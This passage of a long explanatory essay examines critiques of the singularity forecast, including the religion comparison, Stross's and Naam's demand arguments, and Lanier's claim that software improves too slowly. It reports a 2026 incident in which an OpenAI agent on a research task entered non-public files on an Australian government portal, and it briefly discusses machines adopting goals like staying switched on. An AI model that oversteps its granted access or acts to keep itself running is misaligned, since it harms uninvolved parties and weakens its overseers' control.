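A religious appearance could still be weak evidence against a forecast if false forecasts have it more often than true ones. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose someone gives the singularity a 20% chance before noticing that it resembles a religion. Suppose also that 80% of false forecasts of total change look religious, and 60% of true ones do. Out of 1,000 forecasts that are as plausible as this one, 200 are true, and 120 of those look religious. The other 800 are false, and 640 of those look religious. The chance that a religious-looking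 forecast is true is therefore

120 / (120 + 640) ≈ 16%.

The resemblance lowers the probability only from 20% to about 16%, because these numbers assume that true forecasts of total change often look religious too. That assumption seems reasonable, since religions have already promised most of the things people want, and a technology that really did end disease would sound like salvation to anyone who heard about it in advance. If only 10% of true forecasts looked religious, the probability would fall to about 3%. A critic who thinks the resemblance is strong evidence against the forecast therefore needs to show that true forecasts of total change rarely look religious, but there are too few true ones to check.

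The satire also hints at three arguments that don't depend on the resemblance to religion: that fear of death drives believers, that such predictions have always failed, and that nobody can test the belief.

### Are the forecasters afraid of dying?

Thelot presents the singularity as a dream in which technology rescues people from their mortal bodies. In a stricter version of his remark about people who predict a utopia, Kelly claims that people tend to predict an exciting technology for the latest date at which they could still be alive to enjoy it. He named this the Maes-Garreau law after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the author Joel Garreau.

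Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

A forecaster who hoped for rescue might choose any date before their own death, not only one in the last few years of life. Even so, older forecasters should predict shorter waits, because they have less time left. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

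Both tests use data from the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped build and where Sotala worked. Its staff had reason to welcome this result, although the same paper concludes that experts predict AI no better than amateurs do. A more serious limitation is that the predictions concern human-level AI, whereas people hope to escape death mainly through uploading and cures for ageing. Kurzweil may well fit the law even if most forecasters don't.

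There is some evidence that beliefs about death affect attitudes to uploading. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, the people most hesitant about uploading tended to believe in an afterlife and to feel strongly that they matter in the grand scheme of the universe. We would expect this if uploading were a substitute for heaven. But the researchers asked whether uploading was morally acceptable, not whether it would happen, and they say the reasons for the pattern are unclear. Someone who believes in souls may hesitate because they think a brain scan would leave the soul behind.

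The psychology behind the argument is also less secure than it once seemed. Terror management theory holds that people's worldviews developed partly to protect them from the thought of death. Nearly forty years of studies support it, but *Not so terrifying after all?* reports a set of experiments that failed to reproduce its effects.

### Have such predictions always failed?

The argument from past failures does not depend on how forecasters feel about death. A LessWrong contributor called taw argued that belief in the singularity belongs with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and that none of these has come true.

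No successes so far does not mean no chance next time. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for such cases. If something has succeeded *s* times in *n* tries, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that the next try succeeds is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule starts by treating every possible success rate, from never to always, as equally likely, so before any tries it gives a chance of one half. Each failure makes the higher rates less believable and lowers the estimate. If people had made 50 prophecies of a new world and all had failed, the rule would give the next one a chance of 1/52, or about 2%. After 500 failures, the chance would be about 0.2%.

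The record is less informative about forecasts of doom. If a prophecy of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to count it, so we would see only failed prophecies however likely extinction was.

Hanson compares the singularity with something else entirely. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he treats it as a possible successor to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. While people lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers doubled about every quarter of a million years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. After the Industrial Revolution, world output came to double about every 15 years, which was 60 times as fast again. Another jump of between 60 and 250 times would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson says a week to a month, which is faster than these figures imply.)

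Laplace's rule gives a very different answer for this group of cases. Hunting and farming each gave way to a way of life with faster growth. That is two successes in two tries, so the chance that the industrial era will do the same is 3/4. But someone could also apply the rule to the same history by century. About 100 centuries have passed since farming began, and they include two revolutions, so the chance of a revolution in the next century is 3/102.

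| What we count | Successes | Tries | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of a new world (illustrative) | 0 | 50 | about 2% |
| Economic eras that gave way to faster growth | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| Centuries that brought an economic revolution | 2 | 100 | about 3% |

Hanson would object to counting centuries, because the economy now changes much more in a century than it used to. He counts doublings instead. The hunting economy doubled nine times before farming replaced it, the farming economy doubled seven times, and by 2008 the industrial economy had doubled ten times. He writes that another transition seems overdue on that measure.

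The first estimate is about how often forecasters are right, and the others are about how often the world changes. Probably nobody predicted farming before it began, and a third revolution could likewise come even if every published forecast is wrong about its date and cause. The 75% figure also has no date, is not specific to AI, and is based on two cases.

### Which comparison is right?

Yudkowsky replied to both taw and Hanson in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He called their dispute "reference class tennis". A reference class is the group of past cases to which someone compares a new one. If he had to choose a class for self-improving AI, he would group it with the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. Compared with those events, a forecast that things will go on much as before looks far too cautious. But he thinks arguing over the reference class is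 pointless, because we will know which one the event belongs in only after it has happened. People will say it was like the origin of life if there is a hard take-off, like the start of farming if the whole economy speeds up, and like the apocalypse foretold in the Book of Daniel if nothing happens.

Psychologists have good evidence that looking at past cases improves predictions. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline, which was a better prediction than their plans. Yudkowsky accepts this result but argues that it applies only when the past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. That is true of one student's essays but not of great turning points in history.

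Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a good deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He said the important question was how well grounded each side's concepts were, and suggested that Yudkowsky look at how others had fared when they reasoned from ideas like "intelligence" and "self-improving".

Yudkowsky is right that neither prophecies nor economic revolutions resemble the singularity as closely as one essay resembles another. But Hanson's point also stands, because a long chain of untested reasoning doesn't become reliable by being specific. One way to choose between the groups is by why the earlier predictions failed. People who calculated the date of the Second Coming from scripture failed because scripture contains no information about the date. Someone who bases a date on the growth of computing power is at least using relevant information,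 though perhaps badly. Armstrong and Sotala found that some forecasters hadn't even done that. Good's 1962 prediction, which they cite as resting simply on the predictor's feelings, belongs with the prophecies.

### Can anyone test it?

A prediction can fail only if it is testable, so a critic can't easily complain both that singularity forecasts have always failed and that nobody can test them. Armstrong and Sotala looked for a checkable claim in each kind of prediction. Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is already checkable. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, but readers had to study his paper to find out what would count as one. Armstrong and Sotala warn that making a grand claim checkable often weakens it, because more possible futures are then consistent with it.

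Some parts of the singularity forecast pass this test easily. "Soon" can be tested once it is given a date and a definition of human-level AI. Hanson's version of the transformation is also measurable. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the world economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. The claim that the world will change "beyond recognition" is much harder to check.

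A better version of the complaint concerns what believers do when a predicted date passes, as both of Good's dates have. Someone who sets a new date after each disappointment and stays just as confident has made the belief untestable in practice, however precise the dates are, whereas someone who becomes less confident has treated the date as a real test. Because this complaint is about how people hold the belief, a critic would have to show it person by person.

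### What believers reply

The pseudonymous campaigner Singularity Utopia wrote the most indignant reply, *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (2011), arguing that the singularity relies on human skill and makes gods redundant. In the campaigner's view, calling it a religion because it promises a better world is like calling a car a cheetah because both are fast. The campaigner adds that nobody calls heart transplants miracles, though they also improve people's lives.

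A shared promise doesn't make two beliefs the same, but the Bringsjords object more to believers' reasons than to their promises. Saying that the singularity is "based wholly on science" doesn't provide better reasons. The article also looks forward to living forever, travelling freely to any planet and making any product at home for free, so it is unlikely to persuade readers who suspect wishful thinking.

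A stronger reply is that the forecast comes with a mechanism. Prophets who rely on revelation can't explain what will bring about the new world except that God wills it, whereas Good described a process whose steps other people can examine. The physicist Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, put rough probabilities on three of them:

- The chance of human-level machines within a century is between 10% and 90%.
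- If they arrive, the chance that they rapidly make themselves far more intelligent is also between 10% and 90%.
- If that happens, the chance that it transforms the world beyond recognition is between 20% and 90%.

The low figures multiply to 0.2% and the high ones to just over 70%. Nielsen thought anyone outside these ranges was claiming to understand brains and computers better than anybody did. For people with more moderate views, he suggested 1% to 50%. A reader objected that the lower limit depends on how finely he had divided the argument, because splitting one step into two and giving each a wide range would reduce it further. The objection is sound, and the limits don't mean much. But the exercise directs attention to questions about machines, where evidence could change someone's mind. Nielsen thought most of the scorn arose because the idea sounds like science fiction.

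Another reply is that many of these writers, including Vinge and Yudkowsky, fear a disaster. Eden adds that careful writers expect the danger to come from machines that are indifferent to people, and reject the idea of malicious robots. An indifferent machine would not resemble a devil or a divine judge. Christian apocalypses also include disasters, so the comparison still partly fits the pessimists, but wishful thinking is a poor explanation for expecting extinction. A critic could answer that predicting doom is attractive too, because it makes the people who give the warning very important. That may be true of some of them. But if both hope and dread count as signs of a religious motive, almost any strong opinion about the future will qualify, including the opinion that little will change.

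Critics have motives too. Singularity Utopia suggests that science-fiction authors feel threatened because reality is overtaking their stories. The article gives no evidence for this, but people who say that believers fear death often give none either. In the uploading study, a critic might point to the people who approved of uploading and had no afterlife to look forward to, while a believer might point to those who condemned it and felt that they mattered to the universe. If bad motives discredit neither belief nor disbelief, both sides have to return to the arguments.

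### Money and power

Financial interests are easier to establish than a hidden fear of death. In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence serves the companies trying to build it. In his account, executives who warn that their product could end the world present themselves as the only people responsible enough to make it. This helps them raise enormous sums and avoid regulation, and draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, for example to warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs.

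O'Sullivan also finds it suspicious that human-level AI always seems to be five to twenty years away, which is close enough to justify investment now but far enough off that nobody has to answer for the results. Armstrong and Sotala found a similar pattern, with 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) placing human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation they consider is that such a date makes an expert's work look important, with little risk that the prediction will fail during the expert's career. But 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) chose the same range, and most of them had no career in AI to protect, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation, though it may account for some of the dates.

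Forecasters' interests are nevertheless a better reason to doubt a forecast than its resemblance to religion. A company that needs investors has a reason to say superintelligence is near whether or not it is, so its claim is weak evidence. Outsiders can also find out who has money at stake and compare their predictions with those of people who don't, but a likeness to the Book of Revelation allows no such comparison.

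Klement's limit applies here too, since having something to sell does not by itself make people wrong more often than right. The tobacco industry had an obvious interest in denying that smoking was harmful, but it took medical evidence to show that the denial was false. The idea of the singularity also predates the commercial interest in it. Good and Vinge had no AI companies to promote, and O'Sullivan himself traces the idea back to the 1950s. Commercial interests also don't explain resignations like Coxon's.

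O'Sullivan argues that the forecast could help to fulfil itself, because money and researchers go to the predicted kind of AI instead of other kinds. He doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible. The forecast differs from a religious prophecy in this important respect, since believing in the Second Coming does nothing to bring it about. Belief in superintelligence attracts money for data centres, and this investment makes a company's predictions less trustworthy but may also make them more likely to come true. O'Sullivan's main question is who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence people build, which would remain a question even if everyone agreed about the forecast.

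## What were Charles Stross's own arguments against the singularity?

Charles Stross wrote against the singularity partly because readers kept taking him for a believer. In 2026 he was still warning people not to call *Accelerando* optimistic, since humanity is extinct by the end of it. He set out his own view, which he summarized as "Santa Claus doesn't exist," in *Three arguments against the singularity*, posted on his blog, Charlie's Diary, in June 2011.

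The long version is more cautious. Stross begins by conceding that he can't prove there will be no hard take-off, that uploading won't work, or that we don't live in a computer simulation. For any of these, he would have to prove that something very complex, which hardly anyone has attempted, is impossible. Instead he offers guesses about likelihood and concludes that it would be unwise to live as if any of this were coming in his lifetime. In a comment that a reader copied to Hanson's blog, he said he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen", just tired of enthusiasts demanding to know how soon they could upload. Yet before reaching his conclusion, he flatly predicts that there will be no take-off, hard or slow, and his arguments have to support that prediction.

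### Who would buy a machine with a will of its own?

Stross's argument against superintelligence starts from Vinge's route to it, which passes through human-equivalent AI. If nobody builds the human-equivalent machine, nobody gets to the superintelligent one. He thinks nobody is likely to build it, for these reasons:

1. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies, and it lasted because it helped primates survive.
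2. What helped primates survive is of little use to a machine, or to people who have paid for a machine and want work out of it.
3. Engineers will therefore leave out the parts they don't want, such as the need for sleep, laziness, unstable moods and "motivations of its own".

Stross doesn't want his self-driving car to argue with him about where to go, or his robot housekeeper to spend the day watching sport on television.

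Stross also gives ethical and legal reasons to avoid developing conscious software. If conscious minds have value, then shutting down a conscious program may be murder. Programmers who evolve software towards consciousness, discarding the failures in each generation, may be committing genocide. Stross thinks society might restrict such work as tightly as it restricts destructive research on human embryos.

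He also describes a way round the problem, which he took from the novelist Karl Schroeder and used in his own novel *Rule 34*. Consciousness seems to be a mechanism that models the internal states of a body, normally one's own, but some people with brain damage attach their sense of self to an outside object. If engineers could similarly attach a machine's sense of self to the person it looks after, it would feel that person's needs as its own. Stross grants that such a machine might harm its owner by accident, but he thinks it would be no more likely to make itself superintelligent than your right hand is to "grow a motorcycle" and ride away.

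Stross's argument is weakest in its use of "human-equivalent", by which he means a machine with something like a person's consciousness and will. The singularity forecast needs only human-level AI, a machine that can do the same work without copying a human, just as an aeroplane can outfly a bird without flapping its wings. Buyers might pay a great deal for a tireless artificial scientist, even if they would refuse to pay for a lazy one. They would also pay for a tireless computer designer, and designing better machines is the only activity that Good's five steps require.

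Hanson (2011), in *Stross on Singularity*, made a similar reply and called the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He said most thoughtful believers already agree that engineers would make AI helpful and leave out human failings. We can infer little from that about when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, whether it will improve in one place or everywhere, or how fast the economy will grow as a result.

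A reader of Stross's essay raised the traditional answer to it, that a machine may need consciousness and a will to understand language, take hints, drive a car or play chess. If so, the demand for useful machines would produce conscious ones anyway. The reader thought this increasingly unlikely, because by 2011 machines could do half of these things without consciousness. By 2026 they could do all of them, and nobody had needed to set out to make a conscious machine. This supports Stross's view that a machine can be useful without having a self. But it also weakens his conclusion, because buyers who refuse machines with a will, as he expected, can still have every ability that doesn't require one.

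Another reader distrusted any argument that nobody will want to build something, especially when it "sounds really cool". He said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could. He concluded that if it is possible, someone will eventually do it. That is a fair answer if the machine is cheap, but an enthusiast who needs billions of dollars also needs investors, and Stross's point about payback applies to them.

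A machine may also acquire goals that nobody intended. Stross treats motives as a component that engineers put in or leave out, but a machine with a difficult task can adopt further goals that help it finish, such as getting information or staying switched on. A machine whose only goal was to meet its owner's needs might try to become more intelligent in order to meet them better. A hand can't do this because it doesn't plan, but planning is much of what people want from an assistant.

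### Naam's missing incentive

Another novelist, Ramez Naam (2014), makes the argument about demand more fully in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which began as a guest post on Stross's blog. Naam taught at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found, and has no doubt that people can build minds in software. He reasons that brains are only matter, so other matter can do what they do. He uses "strong AI" to mean a machine that is sentient and self-motivated and reasons at least as well as a person, which is closer to Searle's sense than to human-level AI.

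Naam sees three obstacles to building a sentient machine. Nobody is sure how to do it, since decades of theories have produced nothing that resembles sentience. There is also "a huge lack of incentive". Finally, an investor or university that succeeded would have to decide whether it could switch the machine off, experiment on it or deny it a vote.

Most of Naam's evidence concerns the incentive to build sentient AI. The most profitable AI in the world at the time was probably Google's search engine, and nobody was trying to make it sentient. IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was no closer to sentience than the chess computer Deep Blue. A company that wanted sentience would have to pay for research that might take decades, with no obvious product at the end. Naam did expect heavy demand for an AI secretary that could follow complex instructions and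 deal with other people on its owner's behalf. But people had once wrongly supposed that chess and speech recognition needed sentience. He wrote that the secretary could be "all artifice" and that customers would probably prefer it that way.

The novelist William Hertling answered Stross point by point the same month. He argued that inventors had studied heavier-than-air flight for nearly a century before the Wright brothers but lacked a good enough engine, and that AI might also be waiting for a technology to improve. He added that evolution had produced sentience without a theory, and that ethical worries had not stopped people from building nuclear bombs or biological weapons.

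Hertling disputed the claim about incentives by pointing to the billions of dollars already going into the field, including the American and European brain projects. These were mainly neuroscience programmes, so they are weak evidence that anyone was paying for a thinking machine. He had also asked a conference audience who would like to be friends with Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and more than half raised their hands, though people who attend such talks are not typical customers.

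Hertling's best point is that buyers want machines that take initiative. A self-driving car should find a faster route or avoid an accident without waiting for orders. An automated customer-service agent has to please the customer while keeping costs down, so it needs goals, a drive to meet them and some freedom in how it does so. Hertling says this requires "something like opinions and sentience", which goes too far, since one of his own examples of a machine with an opinion is Google Maps. But a machine can pursue a goal in ways its owner didn't foresee whether or not it feels anything.

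Hertling agreed with Naam that a hard take-off was unlikely, and conceded that the singularity might be a hundred years away. He worried that people who believe it is distant will do less to prepare, which is a reason to study the risk but not evidence about when the singularity will happen.

Naam summed up his case by saying that very little work on strong AI was happening because nobody had a reason to do it. If strong AI means sentient machines, he may still be right, because companies in 2026 sell their systems for the work they do. But the argument has failed as a reason to think the singularity is distant. The market for software that could do intellectual work turned out to be enormous, and developers pursued it without needing any interest in sentience.

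### Minds made for bodies

Uploading would avoid the problem of demand, because an uploaded person would already have motives and someone who is dying has an obvious reason to pay. One of Stross's readers suggested that if Moore's law continued, uploaded people could run much faster than real time. Stross doubted that the law would hold. Chipmakers were already working at around 20 nanometres, and if they stacked circuits in layers instead of shrinking them further, the chips would overheat and costs would stop falling.

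He nevertheless thinks uploading is "not obviously impossible" unless one believes that mind and body are separate substances. He expects religious objections. If people have immortal souls, an upload is either a soulless imitation or a soul shut in a box, away from its creator. If the upload is the person, there was no soul, and believers' dead relatives are not in heaven. Stross predicts "a holy war to end holy wars" before the technology becomes widespread.

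Several readers, some of them Christians, told Stross that he underestimated theologians. One pointed out that Christian thinkers had long discussed intelligent beings without souls, including the dwarfs of legend. Others said that a believer could hold that the soul goes wherever the personality goes, or that the uploaded program is not the same person. Another noted that some countries, such as Switzerland, allow assisted suicide without anyone proposing a holy war against them. Religious opposition could stop uploading only if it prevailed in every country able to develop the technology, and a war over uploading presupposes that uploading works.

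The objection about bodies is stronger. Human minds evolved to run human bodies in a physical world, so Stross suspects that the hardest part of uploading will be the body and its surroundings. He cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's biophilia hypothesis that people have an inborn attachment to other living things. He thinks uploaded people would keep drifting back to the real world, or to simulations they couldn't tell from it.

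Stross also cites Moravec, who looked forward to uploading. In a 1993 essay, Moravec compared a human mind in a world of pure software to a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. Every event would have to be translated into something a body could see or touch, and this overhead would push uploaded people to strip away their humanity. Hanson accepts that unmodified uploads would probably lose out in the long run. He considers it an open question whether they would come before other powerful AI, and how long they would dominate before something better replaced them. If they ran the economy for even a few years, the world might change a great deal.

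Naam adds that an IBM supercomputer with 147,456 processors had simulated 1.6 billion neurons and almost nine trillion connections, about as many as a cat's brain has, at one six-hundredth of natural speed. Computers were getting roughly 100 times faster every ten years, so he expected one that could simulate a human brain at full speed by 2035 to 2040. Mapping the connections in a particular brain is harder. The best scanners that leave the patient alive couldn't distinguish anything smaller than a clump of about 10,000 neurons. An electron microscope can show single connections, but someone first has to fill the brain with plastic and cut it into slices 30 nanometres thick.

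Even a perfect diagram might leave something out. The neurons in the IBM simulation had no receptors for chemicals such as serotonin, so Naam asks whether an antidepressant or virtual wine would affect an upload. The simulation also omitted glial cells, which by his account outnumber neurons and which contribute to thought, and the electric fields through which unconnected neurons can affect one another. Naam thinks these omissions may prove unimportant, as engineers can simulate a bridge without simulating each molecule. But nobody will know until someone tries uploading, and he would prefer not to be the first.

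In the comments under his essay, Stross also applied the point about bodies to AI. He wrote that a new human-equivalent program would probably spend its first months making noise and trying to eat its own foot, as babies do, because learning to deal with the physical world is hard. He suspected that a conversational AI would be of little use unless it had first spent a long time learning about the world around it.

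On the most natural reading, this turned out to be wrong. Language models learned to converse from written text, without bodies, and people found plenty of uses for them. Stross could reply that the text came from people who did have bodies, so the models learned indirectly from those people's physical experience as infants. That may be true, but it means that a machine can skip the infant stage he thought unavoidable.

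### The simulation argument

Stross's remaining argument concerns Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a simulation run by our descendants. Stross says that neither he nor anyone else inside the simulation could disprove this, so it would make a good basis for "a postmodern high-tech religion". He also suspects that anyone able to simulate their ancestors would have no interest in ancestors as primitive as us.

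Hanson agrees that only a tiny fraction of our descendants would bother to simulate their ancestors, but the number of simulations also depends on how many descendants there are. Suppose a million times as many people live in the future as have lived so far, and one in a thousand of them simulates a single ancestor. The simulated ancestors would then outnumber the real ones by a thousand to one.

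Neither man's point has much bearing on the singularity, since a thinking machine might or might not be built whether or not we live in a simulation. Stross includes the simulation idea because singularity enthusiasts tend to hold it along with the others, and because it too offers an afterlife without a god.

### The serving hand and the commanding brain

Stross ends by predicting that people will live among "increasingly solicitous machines" that sense and respond to their needs. He expects these machines to have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and he sees a risk of disaster only "if we harbour self-destructive impulses".

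Stross's forecast described the products well. More than a billion people now use AI, most of them through assistants that answer questions and carry out requests. Customers did not ask for machines that would prefer to do something else. Stross had wanted computers that could take a hint and didn't need every instruction spelled out, and today's assistants largely fit that description.

He was much less successful in predicting what the builders would want. Several companies openly pursue superintelligence, and SpaceX made it a large part of its pitch to investors in 2026. Stross assumed that people who expect a return on their money would avoid such machines. The investors seem to have reasoned that a more intelligent machine does more valuable work. They may still be hoping for a servant, like the docile machine in Good's paper, but one far more intelligent than its employer. The contrast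 between the hand and the brain doesn't account for such a servant.

An incident in Australia tests the claim about disaster. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, gained access to a government website during a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files on the site, the Medicare Statistics Portal. The government did not hear of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

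The agent was carrying out a task, not trying to command anybody, but it went where nobody had given it permission to go. Stross had allowed for accidents, but he was thinking of harm to the machine's own user, and this accident harmed a government that had nothing to do with the task. The design he borrowed from Schroeder would not have helped, since a machine that feels only its owner's needs has no reason to respect anyone else's. The harm was minor and limited to one website, so it was far from a disaster, but it came from ordinary research and involved no self-destructive impulse.

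Stross correctly predicted that governments would want to restrain AI, but he expected them to act out of concern for conscious machines. Australia acted to protect people, and the machine's consciousness was not at issue. In November, the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator because of the breach, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). Information Age reported plans for "significant penalties".

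### The "spamularity"

In a later social media post, the undated *THOUGHT FOR THE DAY*, Stross wrote that the singularity "has been cancelled" and replaced by "wall to wall spam generators". He said these were built to pass a version of the Turing test and to persuade gullible people that the generators are intelligent. He called this the "spamularity".

He had coined the word at least six months before the 2011 essay, with a different meaning. In *The case of the missing spamularity*, the linguist Mark Liberman (2010) quotes a blog post in which Stross suggested that AI, if it were possible at all, would emerge from junk mail. Spammers write software that imitates human messages, their opponents write software that detects the imitations, and each side has a strong incentive to beat the other. In effect, one side is trying to pass the Turing test and the other to administer it, so their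 arms race might produce real linguistic intelligence.

Liberman objected that spam wasn't getting cleverer. He quoted some recent machine-written comments, including one that began "hi everyone, my kinfolk is frank", and said he would have given the program a C in an undergraduate class 20 years earlier, "out of pity". He suspected that spammers earn more by sending more messages than by writing better ones. He was right about where progress would come from, since AI companies developed the programs that write fluently and spammers used them afterward.

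The later version of the joke is harder to defend. In another undated post, Stross wrote that language models are only spam generators. When a software developer disagreed, Stross replied that the developer was using code generators, which were "not the same thing", and shouldn't generalise to a public that sees only a "magic talking box". The developer answered that the models were not great at writing but could be useful for research and for organising and summarising material. Code generators are language models too, so by making this distinction Stross concedes that the technology does valuable work for people who know how to check it. His complaint holds for much of what the public reads, but it doesn't fit the agent in Australia, which got into a government's files without fooling a gullible reader.

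## Does software improve too slowly?

Stross doubted that anyone would pay for a machine with a will of its own, and Jaron Lanier, who had accused his colleagues of "cybernetic eschatology", doubted that anyone could program one. Chips had improved exponentially for decades, but software had not, and Kurzweil based his date for the singularity on a calculation about chips. If software keeps lagging, human-level AI could be a long way off even if computing power becomes much cheaper. A machine that tried to improve its own software would also face the problems its makers had failed to solve.

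### Who writes the first program?

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) pointed out that somebody has to write the software that starts the self-improvement, and that people had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write it. Believers hoped instead that programs would evolve through random variation and selection. Lanier had taken part in such research and enjoyed it, but after more than a decade the research had not improved software in general.

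Ordinary software seemed to be getting worse. Lanier called this a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs become slower and more bloated as processors get faster, until they use up the added speed. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching, but his new one, though far faster in every respect, had to run overnight. He admitted he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

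Lanier blamed much of software's slow improvement on brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so a single wrong character can stop an otherwise perfect program. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from superintelligent robots about to consume it. As a program grows, more of it consists of old code that nobody dares to replace, and pieces written by different people at different times clash in subtle ways. Programmers in a hurry leave these problems to their successors, and the rapid improvement of hardware keeps them in a hurry.

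Lanier also argued that complex systems tend to have layers, such as an operating system that changes slowly and applications on top of it that change quickly. In every example he knew, a layer that could change fast couldn't change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Some of his colleagues imagined running a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, on Linux until Moore's law made it big enough to have an insight and rewrite the operating system. Lanier thought the trade-off between speed and depth of change would prevent this.

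He did not claim to have settled whether software is unwieldy by nature or only because people write it badly. He wrote that if the singularity forecasts had any credibility, this was the most important question about the future of mankind.

### Older versions of the complaint

A more careful case was already 14 years old. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, predicted that no single technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Frederick Brooks divided their work into an accidental part, which comes from clumsy tools and languages, and an essential part, which consists of working out exactly what the program should do and checking that the design is right. If a fraction *s* of the work is accidental, then removing all of it speeds up the job by a factor of

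1 / (1 − *s*).

A tenfold gain therefore requires nine-tenths of the work to be accidental. If only half of it is, productivity can at most double. Brooks believed earlier advances had already removed most of the accidental difficulty. Programming languages closer to human notation, for example, had made programmers at least five times as productive.

Brooks thought the essential part would stay hard because no two parts of a large program are alike and users keep asking for changes. Programmers also have to fit the program to payroll rules, other companies' file formats and other things people made up, and they can't hope to find simple laws beneath these as physicists can in nature. He did not expect AI to help much either, because the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

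Brooks thought hardware had improved unusually fast, which made software and every other technology look slow by comparison. In 30 years, computers had come to offer a million times more performance for the same money, a gain no other technology had matched since civilisation began. He expected programmers to achieve a tenfold gain eventually by combining many methods with steady effort.

Wirth's law is the slogan that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. The Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth offered it "with a touch of humor" in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) and credited it to Martin Reiser. Wirth recalled that a text editor had once needed only 8,000 bytes of memory, while its successors needed 100 times as much to do nearly the same job. He blamed the pressure to reach the market first and vendors who add every feature customers ask for.

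Wirth also had evidence on Lanier's question of whether the trouble is inherent. He and a colleague, Jürg Gutknecht, wrote a complete system called Oberon in three years, and its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. They managed this by leaving out everything they considered inessential, including icons. So at least some bloat comes from choices that people could make differently, although most customers evidently wanted icons.

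In a column about why software lags behind hardware, Slater (1998) wrote that he thought PCs probably already had enough power to run a truly useful writing assistant. He thought nobody could create the software, though, because it would need an understanding of meaning that programmers didn't have.

### What a million times the power buys

If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles 20 times in 30 years, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Lanier expected a computer a million times faster than his own to be a cheap consumer product by about 2030. But he warned that making a problem twice as large usually makes it take much more than twice as long to solve. How far the extra power goes depends on how steeply the cost rises:

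| How the cost grows | Example | What a million times the power can handle |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the size | Reading through a list | A list a million times longer |
| Slightly faster than the size | Sorting a list of a million items | A list about half a million times longer |
| As the square of the size | Comparing every item with every other | A list about 1,000 times longer |
| Doubling with each added unit | Trying every combination of yes-or-no choices | 20 more choices |

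In the last row, someone who could check every combination of 40 choices in 2000 could check every combination of only 60 in 2030, despite an enormous improvement in computing.

Lanier's example doesn't fit this explanation very well. Indexing files is mostly reading and sorting, so the work grows only a little faster than the number of files. He suggested a better explanation himself, that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of disk connections, so the processor spent the night waiting for data.

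The table's steep rows rule out reaching intelligence by trying every possibility, but people don't think that way either. A chess player looks at a few promising moves, and a delivery company accepts a route slightly longer than the shortest. The table shows how much computation exact answers require, and a program that needs only good guesses may avoid most of it.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, attributed Lanier's view to "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's phrase for people too immersed in current difficulties to see where their field is going. His main example was the human genome. In 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and they scoffed at a plan to finish in 15 years. At a constant speed the job would have taken 10,000 years. If the speed doubles every year, though, the total after *n* years is 2ⁿ − 1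 ten-thousandths, which passes 10,000 in the fourteenth year.

The example shows how badly experts can misjudge exponential progress. But the genome has a known length, and the biochemists already had a working method of sequencing it that only needed to be faster. Lanier complained that nobody had a method for writing an intelligent program.

Kurzweil had better evidence from speech recognition. In 1985 a $5,000 program recognised 1,000 words, could not follow continuous speech and needed three hours of training by its user. By 2001 a $50 program recognised 100,000 words of continuous speech after five minutes of training. He also invited Lanier to do a day's work on a 15-year-old computer. He argued that programs respond slowly because users keep demanding more from them, and that the delays would soon vanish if people were willing to do without new features. Wirth had made much the same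 argument, but he thought people should give up the extra features.

Kurzweil implicitly conceded that programming improves much more slowly than hardware. He estimated that the productivity of software developers doubles about every six years. That is a factor of 3.2 over a decade, which is well within Brooks's limit, and a factor of 32 over 30 years, compared with a million for chips. But he argued that intelligence would not depend on progress in ordinary programming, because researchers would copy the brain's methods region by region and have the software by around 2030.

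### Programs that nobody writes line by line

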